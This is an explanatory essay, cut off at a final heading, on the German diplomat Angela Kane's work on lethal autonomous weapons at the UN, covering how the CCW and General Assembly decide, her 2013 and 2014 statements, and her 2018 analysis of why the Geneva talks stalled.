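# Angela Kane on autonomous weapons, AI and arms control diplomacy

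## Who Angela Kane is and how the UN talks on autonomous weapons work

Angela Kane is a German diplomat who served as the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs from March 2012 to May 2015. During her term, states began international talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks continue in Geneva and have not yet produced a treaty. Kane spoke about these weapons in office, and since 2015 she has commented from Vienna on them and on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) more widely. She approaches the subject as a diplomat rather than an engineer, and her arguments are hard to follow without knowing how UN disarmament bodies reach decisions.

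### Her career and the powers of her office

Kane spent most of her career outside disarmament. She joined the UN staff in 1977, after working for the World Bank and in private industry, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Angela Kane of Germany as Assistant Secretary-General for Political Affairs*. In the late 1980s she worked on disarmament issues and the World Disarmament Campaign, a public information programme. She then helped with the negotiations to end the conflict in El Salvador, directed the political department's Americas and Europe division, and served as deputy head of the UN mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea. In 2004 she became Assistant Secretary-General for General Assembly and Conference Management, responsible for the day-to-day running of meetings at UN headquarters in New York.

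According to *Ms Angela Kane*, a profile by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), Kane was Assistant Secretary-General for Political Affairs from 2005 to 2008 and Under-Secretary-General for Management from 2008 to 2012. In the first post she worked on conflict prevention in every region except Africa, and in the second she was in charge of staff, finance and procurement. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon then chose her for the disarmament post. She had more than 35 years' experience in the UN by then, according to UN News' *New UN advisers on Africa and disarmament affairs announced*. She led the UN's 2013 investigation of alleged chemical weapons use in Syria, probably the best-known work of her term. In March 2015 Ban announced that she would step down, and he named Kim Won-soo as acting successor in the United Nations' *Following Decision by High Representative for Disarmament Affairs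 Angela Kane*.

A High Representative heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and advises the Secretary-General on arms control. The rest of the job is largely convening meetings and giving speeches. In 2013 and 2014, for example, Kane took part in consultations in Glion and Geneva on a possible conference about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. She later described the experience in a paper listed on VCDNP's *Angela Kane* page. UNODA's list of her 2012 speeches includes addresses to a nuclear security workshop in New Delhi and to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. UNODA also provides the secretariat for the Geneva talks.

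The post carries no vote, and its holder cannot bind states. Even the Secretary-General can only urge them to act. António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that he urged delegates in a video message that November to move towards a legally binding instrument. They declined to commit to one. Izumi Nakamitsu, who now holds Kane's old post, could only comment on the result. She called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

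This limit affects how we should judge Kane's influence. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, praised her in its 2015 piece *UN's Angela Kane on killer robots* for "leading efforts" on the issue, but it was an ally. States made the decision to open talks in November 2013. Whatever Kane contributed came through persuasion and her staff's work, which leave little trace in the record.

### Her posts since 2015

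Kane still holds two of her Vienna posts. She has been a Senior Fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training institute, since October 2015, according to her VCDNP profile. She has also been Vice President of the International Institute for Peace since 2016, according to that institute's *EXECUTIVE BOARD*.

Kane no longer works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation concerned with nuclear and biological dangers. She was its Sam Nunn Distinguished Fellow in 2021 and 2022 and then a senior adviser. NTI's *Angela Kane* lists her as a former fellow, and the International Institute for Peace's *TEAM* gives August 2024 as the end of her advisory role. Her work there was only loosely connected with AI, since NTI engaged her mainly for its programme on catastrophic biological risks.

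Kane's post closest to AI is her seat on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. She joined in October 2022, telling the Partnership in a statement that societies are "not prepared for AI politically, legally or ethically". She is probably still on the board. The Partnership did not include her among the departing directors it announced in August 2025, and the International Institute for Peace still describes her as a director. The Partnership's *Our Team* page lists her as treasurer, but this is weaker evidence because the page is out of date and still lists three directors whose departure was announced that August.

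She has also held two smaller advisory roles on AI, both now over. She was a reserve member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Carnegie Council's *Angela Kane* lists her as a former member of the advisory board of an AI and equality project. Much of her current work concerns nuclear weapons. In September 2026 she was due to give a talk, Young Professionals in Foreign Policy's *The UN and the Nuclear Threat* (2026), on the UN's role in nuclear disarmament and her own career.

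### Autonomous weapons and the law that covers them

States have no agreed legal definition of LAWS. Some of those that gave the Secretary-General their views for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) drew on the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which covers any weapons system that can select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. A weapon with quite simple software can meet this definition if no person chooses the particular target, and some states told the Secretary-General that LAWS need not contain AI at all.

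The American MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted drone. Its crew on the ground watches video from the aircraft, identifies a target and decides whether to fire. Software may do much of the flying, but a person makes each attack decision, so the Reaper is not by itself an autonomous weapon. The operator of Israel's Harpy, by contrast, picks an area and launches the aircraft, which circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar signal and then dives into the source. Nobody approves that particular radar as a target. The Harpy therefore fits the Red Cross definition, although it has been on the market for decades and does not depend on anything like modern AI.

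The boundary is also disputed for defensive weapons. Several states argued in the United Nations report that some automatic anti-aircraft and missile defence systems should fall outside the category because they are defensive, they follow fixed rules to detect and engage targets, and armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy. A treaty that excluded these systems would cover far fewer existing weapons than one based on a literal reading of the Red Cross wording.

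News coverage often blurs the line between drones and LAWS. Deen, for instance, wrote of the growing deployment of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in Ukraine and elsewhere, but people still steer many of these drones and choose their targets. The Associated Press was more careful. It reported that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, but their use is not yet widespread.

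International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This second rule requires a judgement about a particular situation, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether anyone can make that judgement before the weapon has found its target. In the 2024 United Nations report, states recalled that international law applies in full to LAWS. They disagree about whether the existing rules are enough.

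One of those existing rules is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own Article 36 review and need not publish the result. A careful government may therefore reject or modify a weapon that another fields, and neither will necessarily know how the other reached its conclusion.

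Meaningful human control is a proposed standard under which a human must keep real control over decisions to attack. States suggested to the Secretary-General that it could require, among other things, that the people in charge know what the system can do and where it will operate, can limit its targets, area and duration of use, and can switch it off. Several added that a person whose actions have no material effect on the choice of target would not count as being in control. The United Nations report also included the view that a focus on meaningful human control is not useful, and that no single standard could suit every weapon and situation.

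### How the Geneva talks work

States have discussed LAWS since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The CCW is a framework convention whose main text contains general provisions. The restrictions are in five protocols, which cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosive remnants of war, and weapons that leave undetectable fragments. A state can belong to the convention without accepting every protocol. Supporters of regulation want to add a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

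To create a protocol, the parties first agree to discuss a subject. They have discussed LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. The group reports back to the parties, who meet regularly and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. The parties may then adopt a negotiating mandate, which is a decision to negotiate a treaty text rather than just discuss the subject. If the negotiations succeed, the parties adopt the protocol, and it binds the states that ratify it.

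The CCW parties customarily make each of these decisions by consensus, so a single state can stop a treaty by objecting to any one of them. Kane later tried to explain why many states still prefer this forum.

The First Committee decides by majority vote, and divided votes are routine. According to the United Nations account of the 2025 session, 49 of the 63 texts the committee adopted went to a recorded vote.

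A draft resolution on the illicit trade in small arms shows how much the voting rule matters. Japan, Colombia and South Africa put it to the First Committee in October 2026. 178 states voted in favour, only the United States voted against, and nobody abstained, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The draft passed and went on to the full Assembly. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have blocked it, and the sponsors would have had to drop the text or rewrite it until the United States could accept it.

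More often, a proposal is rewritten, as happened to the one for a LAWS protocol at the Review Conference in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries had backed binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By half past three in the morning on the last night, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold's account is not neutral, since it was written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press described the same softened outcome. The United States also resisted stronger language, though under the consensus rule Russia's refusal alone would have been enough to block it.

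Russia has had no such power in the General Assembly. In 2023 it voted against the First Committee's first resolution on LAWS, along with Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, but the resolution passed with 164 votes in favour and 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Two years later the full Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

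The majority gained little from these votes. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation and creates no new law on weapons. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views, which led to the 2024 report. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025), which returned the matter to the body where one state can block it. The Assembly could instead vote to open its own treaty negotiations. Russia and the United States could not veto that decision, but they could refuse to sign the treaty, which would then not bind two of the countries whose weapons its supporters most want to restrict.

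## 2013 to 2015: bringing autonomous weapons to the UN's disarmament bodies

### Heyns's report and the first debate

Autonomous weapons first came before UN member states as a human rights problem. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was then a UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. In April 2013, in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked every state to declare a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for LAWS. The moratorium would cover at least testing, production, transfer, deployment and use, and would last until states had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of lawyers, roboticists, soldiers and ethicists to propose that framework within a year.

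Heyns left open whether a ban should follow. He thought some of these weapons, such as a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). A machine would have much more trouble telling a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. He also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they did not have to risk their own soldiers. He gave most weight to a moral question, arguing that if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using one.

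More than twenty states debated the report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers, while Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) by Article 36, a British campaign group. The United States, Germany and Austria were willing to keep talking. Only the United Kingdom opposed both a moratorium and a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. The European Union also thought existing law sufficient but wanted an arms control forum to discuss the weapons. In *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots*, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, called the British position "meaningless and even disingenuous" because neither the public nor parliament had debated the weapons.

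Jarmo Sareva read out Kane's statement on behalf of her office. The longest published passage is in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). Kane argued that autonomous weapons call into question "the adequacy of measures to implement the rules of armed conflict". This wording was cautious, since it questioned how states apply the rules rather than the rules themselves. Her office also cited the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that states can act before a weapon is in place. Neither campaign group reported that she had backed the moratorium.

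### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

Kane mainly argued in the statement that there must be "adequate human accountability at all times" for the rules of armed conflict to serve their purpose of protecting civilians from unacceptable harm. Investigators can ask a soldier who shoots a civilian what he saw and why he fired, but when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, no person made the final decision to fire. Kane asked how states could maintain accountability in such a case but did not offer an answer.

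Heyns had already considered who could be held responsible. A robot has no moral agency, so punishing it would be meaningless. The law holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act, but a commander may not understand the weapon's software well enough for a court to convict. Programmers and manufacturers might pay civil damages, but many people contribute to such a machine, and the victims would often have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so. Heyns concluded that if none of these people could reasonably bear responsibility, states should regard the weapon as unlawful.

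Opponents of a ban argue that an autonomous weapon is still a weapon, and that the state and the commander who deploy it remain responsible for what it does. Schmitt's (2013) reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, opened with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. States later accepted part of this argument. In November 2017, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) concluded that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapons system in armed conflict, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*.

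The reply seems right about states. If an army's weapon unlawfully destroys a clinic, the government still owes reparation even though no soldier chose the clinic. There also isn't much of a gap in accountability when the crime is deliberate. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Docherty (2014) accepted in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts* that a person who intentionally used such a weapon to commit a crime could presumably be held criminally responsible.

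Responsibility for accidents is harder to assign. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that has passed its tests over an area where he has good reason to expect only enemy vehicles, and it attacks a bus full of civilians. He did not intend the attack and could not reasonably have foreseen it, so he has probably committed no crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) called the lack of accountability a key objection to the weapons and pointed to "significant hurdles" to holding individuals to account. Yet the law already tolerates some deaths of this kind, such as when a guided missile malfunctions or a soldier makes an honest mistake. Autonomous weapons would probably make such deaths more common, because more would depend on software that the commander cannot check.

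States could reduce the problem without a ban. Heyns suggested that they assign responsibility before each use, fit recording devices and review the footage after every lethal attack. They could also divide responsibility among several people or amend the rules on command responsibility. He noted that a robot's digital record might allow closer scrutiny than soldiers usually receive. Kane's question therefore supports regulation at least as well as prohibition. The moral objection, however, would stand even if a named officer were responsible for every attack.

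### The tortoise and the hare

Kane made her case to a wider public in a July 2013 Huffington Post article, *Killer robots and the rule of law*. She described a race between the "tortoise" of slow-changing law and institutions and the "hare" of fast-moving weapons technology. The article distinguished autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones and used the term "killer robots", which Kane later said she had always regretted.

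She wrote that the problem "requires some global standards" and proposed the First Committee as a place where governments could consider principles and make recommendations. She did not say what the standards should contain or call for a ban, although she thought a ban would be easier to achieve before an industry had grown up around the weapons. She first asked for a thorough examination of the issues, during which states should show "utmost restraint and maximum transparency" in development and testing. Heyns's proposed moratorium went further and would have stopped testing altogether.

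Two of the article's examples are weak. Kane pointed out that the General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, set up a commission to propose the elimination of nuclear weapons before any country had fully integrated them into its security policy. But the United States had already used them in war, and the commission failed. She also recommended Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the outline of a code to keep military robots within the laws of war. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure any human being, whereas the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants. A robot that obeyed Asimov's laws would be useless as an anti-personnel weapon, so recommending them amounted to arguing for a ban, which Kane was not yet doing. Her example of blinding lasers is much better, because states did prohibit those in advance.

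### From human rights to disarmament

In a 2018 conference paper, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kane recalled meeting Heyns shortly after he released his report and raising it repeatedly with member states. She wanted to move the deliberations from the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, to the First Committee, "where I felt it clearly belonged". She added that this was perhaps over-ambitious.

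The report Kane described in 2018 was one on armed drones, which Heyns submitted to the General Assembly later in 2013. He accepted that drones were not illegal in themselves and urged the states that used them to be open about their use, investigate misuse and pay reparations. His April report on autonomous weapons had gone to the Human Rights Council in Geneva, not to the Third Committee. Kane's article of July 2013 discussed the April report and already recommended the First Committee, so she probably conflated the two reports in 2018. If she did lobby mainly about drones, she achieved little, since the talks that followed were about autonomous weapons.

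Kane could also work through the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, a group of independent experts that took up new weapons technologies at both of its 2013 sessions. She addressed both sessions, and a member of her office briefed the first. The board agreed that humans controlled existing armed drones and that concerns about them mainly involved compliance with existing law, but it thought fully autonomous weapons might need disarmament measures. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013), the board recommended a comprehensive study, followed by talks in a forum such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

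Ban Ki-moon told the board in March 2014 that he had acted on its recommendations the previous November by urging the CCW's parties to look at all aspects of autonomous weapons, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters concludes its 61st session* (2014). At the same session, Kane thanked the board for its "big impact" on the parties' decision to hold talks, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advising the UN Secretary-General* (2014) reported. Her praise was generous, since the board had wanted the study to come first and states went straight to the talks.

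The First Committee discussed the weapons in October 2013. Kane wrote in 2018 that sixteen countries there had supported action under the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also counted sixteen at the time, but its count included every country that raised the subject. In the extracts the campaign published in *More states speak out at UN* (2013), only about half of the sixteen, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, called the CCW a suitable place for talks. Costa Rica wanted states to consider national moratoria, and Egypt wanted regulations before anyone deployed the weapons. The committee passed no resolution on the weapons that year.

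France did most of the diplomatic work. Its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was to chair the CCW meeting in November 2013, and by October France was consulting other governments about a mandate. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013), he proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on 11 November, and the parties extended it to four days. They adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November.

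The mandate required the experts only to meet in May 2014 and discuss the questions that new technologies raised in this field. Simon-Michel would then report on his own responsibility, so the participants did not have to agree on the text, as Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013) explained. This suited the United States, which had told the First Committee that it wanted an "informal, exploratory discussion". States that opposed a treaty had little reason to object, since nobody had to commit to regulation.

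Kane had no visible part in the decision. The speeches listed for that week in UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2013)* were to the Seoul Defense Dialogue and a joint conference of the UN and South Korea. In Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013), the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey credited scientists, UN rapporteurs, campaigners and France, but did not mention Kane. Knuckey was close to some of the people she praised, having advised an earlier rapporteur and the scientists' group. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, too, singled out Simon-Michel for thanks in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013). The public record supports only the modest claim that Kane argued early for a disarmament forum, and that her office and the board helped make the idea respectable.

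Kane was right that disarmament diplomats had the relevant expertise, but the forum they chose was designed for weapons of war. Police and border guards could also use autonomous weapons, and human rights law restricts the use of force more strictly than IHL does. Heyns told a meeting in New York that October that no single forum could deal with every aspect of the subject, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York* (2013). In 2015, Human Rights Watch was still asking the Human Rights Council to keep the weapons on its agenda.

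### Her call for a ban

In early July 2014, two months after the first expert meeting, Kane was still using careful official language that left room for some lawful use of autonomous weapons. She told the advisory board of "a widespread view that such weapons must be subject to meaningful human control", and said that how armed forces could use them lawfully "remains unresolved", according to Article 36's *Presentation to UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on disarmament* (2014).

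By the end of August she had gone much further. In an interview with the Daily Telegraph, published as *Killer robots a small step away and must be outlawed* (Farmer, 2014), she said that a weapon launched without human intervention "should be outlawed". She argued that such a weapon "dehumanises" war and makes it "faceless", which is close to Heyns's moral objection and goes beyond her 2013 point about accountability. She presented part of this as her personal belief, and acknowledged that the decision lay with the states able to develop the weapons. The UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific advertised the interview under the heading *High Representative Kane in Telegraph (UK) Article Calling for Pre-emptive Ban* (2014).

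She also returned to accountability, asking, "Who has the responsibility and who has the liability?" She said no weapon should exist unless accountability was clear for whoever guided or launched it. A rule that made the person who launches an autonomous weapon answerable would meet that demand, so the case for a ban rests mainly on her belief that no weapon should ever fire without human intervention.

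Kane also wanted governments to be more open about their programmes, and said that major military powers had been reluctant to discuss the subject. Heyns had suggested that states could at least publish the procedures for their Article 36 reviews, even if they kept the results secret. Kane also said that many developing countries feared others would use the weapons on their territory, as had happened with remotely piloted drones.

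The "small step" in the headline came from Kane's comparison with self-driving cars, which companies were then testing on public roads. She said it was "only just a small step" from these to weapons that act without human intervention, but she did not give a date or name a weapon. Huw Williams, an editor at IHS Jane's International Defence Review, disagreed in the same article. He knew of no programme to build killer robots, and TimesLIVE's *Killer robots ready to suit up* quoted him as saying that "autonomy at the moment is quite limited". An operator gave a machine its task and waypoints, and the machine worked out an efficient route. Like Kane, though, he worried that a mistake by an autonomous weapon would create "a real problem with accountability".

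Williams described the machines of 2014 fairly, but a weapon can select and attack a target without the "real thinking" he was looking for. Heyns had already listed the radar-hunting Harpy and South Korean guard robots that people operated but that had an "automatic mode". In this sense the step was even smaller than Kane suggested. But a car that can follow a road is poor evidence that a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter, which was the ability that mattered most for the law.

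The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), which had always wanted a ban, met Kane in June and October 2014 to discuss bringing more women into the CCW talks and other UN disarmament work. She supported the idea, and the campaign was pleased that the organisers had confirmed several women as speakers for the expert meeting of April 2015. It praised her in March 2015 as she prepared to leave office, though it was an ally with an interest in encouraging her successor to be as helpful. Even so, it said only that the November 2013 decision came "during Kane's tenure", not that she had brought it about. It credited her more directly for her public statements, which it said had helped to explain the concerns about the weapons and the need for new global standards.

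## 2016 to 2018: the case for urgency and her account of why the talks stalled

### Davos and the scientists' letters

On 21 January 2016, eight months after leaving office, Kane joined a televised panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos on what would happen if robots went to war. The other speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Alan Winfield, a British professor of robot ethics; and Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. Time magazine helped develop the session, according to the World Economic Forum's *What If* (2016).

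Kane was gloomy about the diplomacy. "It may be too late," she said, as Sailhan (2016) reported in *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum*. She explained that many governments' representatives did not understand the technology because only some advanced countries were developing it. She also said the Geneva talks had made little progress since 2014, according to The Next Web's *40 countries are working on killer robots and there's no law* (2016). Carr put the number of countries working on autonomous weapons at 40, which is hard to reconcile with Kane's account unless he was counting research only loosely related to them.

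All the panelists wanted quick diplomatic action, according to The Independent's *Delegates at Davos held a meeting about the dangers*. Carr wanted a human to decide when to use a weapon and to be able to stop it afterwards. Winfield warned that a robot in a chaotic environment behaves chaotically.

Unlike the others, Russell thought that strategic arguments would "win the day" with governments, though he himself opposed the weapons for ethical reasons. He believed the United States had renounced biological weapons because almost anybody might one day use them, and he hoped the same would happen with robots. This was useful advice, since Kane's 2014 call for a ban had rested mainly on a moral belief. But a strategic argument works only if a powerful state fears its enemies' autonomous weapons more than it values its own. Three months later in Geneva, American diplomats again spoke favourably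 of autonomy in weapons, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Kane also drew on two open letters. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They thought such weapons could be feasible within years and might become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". By Kane's count, nearly 4,000 researchers signed the letter and more than 22,000 other people endorsed it. In August 2017, 116 leading figures in robotics and AI wrote to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), warning of a "third revolution in warfare" and offering technical advice. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this letter came just when the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had been due to hold a meeting, which the parties had cancelled.

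The letters are good evidence that people who understood the technology took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence about timing. The signatories had no special knowledge of whether a treaty would work.

### Her December 2016 essay

Kane developed her own case in an essay for The Cipher Brief, a security news site. PassBlue also published the essay, as *Autonomous Weapons*. She began by conceding that killer robots did not yet exist and that AI brought many benefits in health care and rescue work. She also accepted that people who control weapons make mistakes through stress or inattention, and found it "hard to refute" that automation could reduce such errors.

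The United States and Israel had been making a stronger version of this point in Geneva. American diplomats argued that autonomy could make weapons more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), Israel said that prudent use of the weapons might even promote compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). The US government later set out examples from existing practice in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018).

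In 2018, delegates discussed an anti-tank artillery shell that armed forces had used for fifteen years. Its operator chooses only the target area. The shell then releases two munitions that scan the ground with heat and radar sensors and destroy themselves if they find no target. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the presenter argued that this precision gave the weapon a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

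That is reasonable evidence about tanks, but picking out a fighter in a crowd is much harder. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, told the same group that otherwise accurate deep learning systems make glaring errors with great confidence. Precision also does not always require a machine to choose the target, since a person can select a vehicle and let a missile guide itself to it. Machines have a clearer advantage where people react too slowly. Mary Cummings of Duke University thought that autonomous weapons would therefore discriminate better than people, but only if engineers first solved the machines' perception problems.

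Kane answered that fewer casualties for the attacker could "lower the threshold for the use of force", a worry that Heyns had raised in 2013. This argument applies even if the weapons are accurate. Politicians plausibly prefer wars that put fewer of their own soldiers at risk. In a poll at Davos, the audience was more willing to sacrifice robots than its own sons and daughters, though such a poll may be weak evidence. But Kane cited no study to support the conjecture that governments would therefore fight more often. She acknowledged that the argument also applies to remotely piloted drones. Requiring a human to approve every attack would not meet this objection, because the attacker's soldiers would still be safe.

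She also feared that the technology would spread to armed groups. Anyone could order a drone on the internet, she wrote, and adding explosives was cheap and easy. This was a sound point about drones, but it was less certain that autonomous weapons would spread in the same way, because a group that buys a drone still relies on a person to recognise the target. Her fear was still reasonable, because software is easy to copy once written. A treaty might limit mass production but would do little to stop an armed group from adapting civilian products.

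Kane worried most about weapons with no human in the loop, and again raised the questions of accountability and of machines deciding over life and death. But her conclusion was milder than her 2014 call for a ban. She wanted "precautionary measures" as soon as possible. She wrote that if states could not stop an arms race, they should build on humanitarian principles.

### Five meetings in Geneva

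In May 2018, Kane presented a paper at a conference on ethics and AI in New York, and Carnegie Council published it. She reviewed the CCW's five meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and tried to explain why they had achieved so little. The figures below come from Wareham's reports on those meetings (May 2014, April 2015, April 2016, November 2017 and April 2018), each titled *Report on Activities*.

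| Meeting | States attending | States backing a ban | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014, informal | 87 | 5 | Chair's personal report; states later agreed to meet again |
| April 2015, informal | 90 | 8 | Chair's personal report; states later let the next meeting recommend further work |
| April 2016, informal | 94 | 14 | Recommendation for a formal group, which the Review Conference created in December |
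| November 2017, first GGE meeting | 86 | 22 | Agreed conclusions, and a recommendation for ten more days of talks in 2018 |
| April 2018, second GGE meeting | 84 | 26 | No formal decision; chair's summary |

Kane gave the same attendance for 2015 and 2016 but reported only 84 states in November 2017 and 82 in April 2018. Both figures are probably too low. Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, also counted 86 states in November 2017, and Wareham listed 84 by name for April 2018. Kane counted 21 states in favor of a ban in November 2017, but Uganda became the 22nd on the fourth day of that meeting. These discrepancies do not affect her observation that attendance fell after 2016.

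Of the 26 states the campaign counted as ban supporters, 25 supported its full ban. The exception was China, which said in April 2018 that it wanted a protocol against using fully autonomous weapons but not against developing or producing them. Under such a protocol, a state could build and stockpile the weapons and be ready to use them if it ever abandoned the treaty. On the day of China's announcement, its air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

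Support for some kind of treaty was wider. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, called for a legally binding instrument in November 2017. But by May 2018 the campaign counted only about 32 states that had said they wanted to negotiate new law.

### Her diagnosis

Kane argued that the consensus rule suited the states that did not want a treaty. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected negotiations in April 2018, and any one of them could block negotiations in Geneva. They had no veto in the General Assembly, which a majority of states had used in 2017 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons against the wishes of the nuclear powers. Kane wrote that memories of this were "still very raw".

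This is the best-supported part of her diagnosis. The objectors had stated their position openly, and the United States said in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that the law of war was already a "robust and appropriate framework". According to Wareham, four of the five had also strongly opposed discussing even politically binding measures in November 2017.

Unpaid dues caused a different kind of delay. The parties had planned two weeks of talks for 2017, with the first in April, or in August if they had not met the financial conditions by 1 March, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Kane wrote only that the April meeting fell through because states had not paid their dues. The organisers first postponed it to August and then cancelled it. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. It paid later that year, which allowed the November meeting to go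 ahead, and called for a ban there. The group lost a week of talks because of the unpaid dues, but they did not create the deadlock, since the main debtor did not oppose a treaty.

Kane was harder on the chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. She called his approach "very conservative" and his discussion paper "essentially unambitious". People she consulted thought he was keeping the talks going without moving them forward. She preferred the style of his German predecessor, Michael Biontino, who had consulted widely and asked other ambassadors to help run the sessions as "friends of the chair". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017) described the process as "aiming low and going slow".

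In an earlier interview that Kane quoted, Gill had argued that states could not examine solutions "if we don't have the diagnosis right". He wanted them to understand the technology and its military and legal consequences before choosing a policy. At the end of the November 2017 meeting, he told reporters that it would be "unwise for us to rush", as AFP reported in *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). He also told delegates that, from a national perspective, he shared their disappointment with the draft report.

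His defence has some merit. In a statement published by the Arms Control Association, the American delegation said in April 2018 that many governments, including its own, were still trying to understand the issue. But states had already discussed definitions for three years. Further study could not settle a disagreement that was partly political, because a government that wants to keep a weapon has good reason to prefer a definition that excludes it.

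Kane probably exaggerated how much the chair mattered. Biontino's meetings did not have to agree on a policy, while Gill needed the consent of Russia and the United States for his report. The 2016 meeting could make recommendations because the parties had given it that power in November 2015, under a Sri Lankan president. Discussions had also moved slowly under Biontino. Two participants wrote in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that the main issues were still those of 2014: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews.

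Kane's last explanation was that many delegates lacked the legal and scientific background to argue forcefully. She had said much the same at Davos, and Wareham's account of the 2014 meeting supports her, since few states then had a national policy. Yet the five states that rejected negotiations in 2018 included some of the most technically capable. Better advice might have helped the majority draft a treaty, but it would not have removed those five states' objections.

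She also complained that fewer AI specialists attended in 2018 and that a panel of five "official participants" seemed to mirror the five permanent members of the Security Council. She was mistaken about the panel. The United Nations report shows that the panellists were independent experts, all of them professors, and that one came from Belgium and none from France.

### Was a ban premature?

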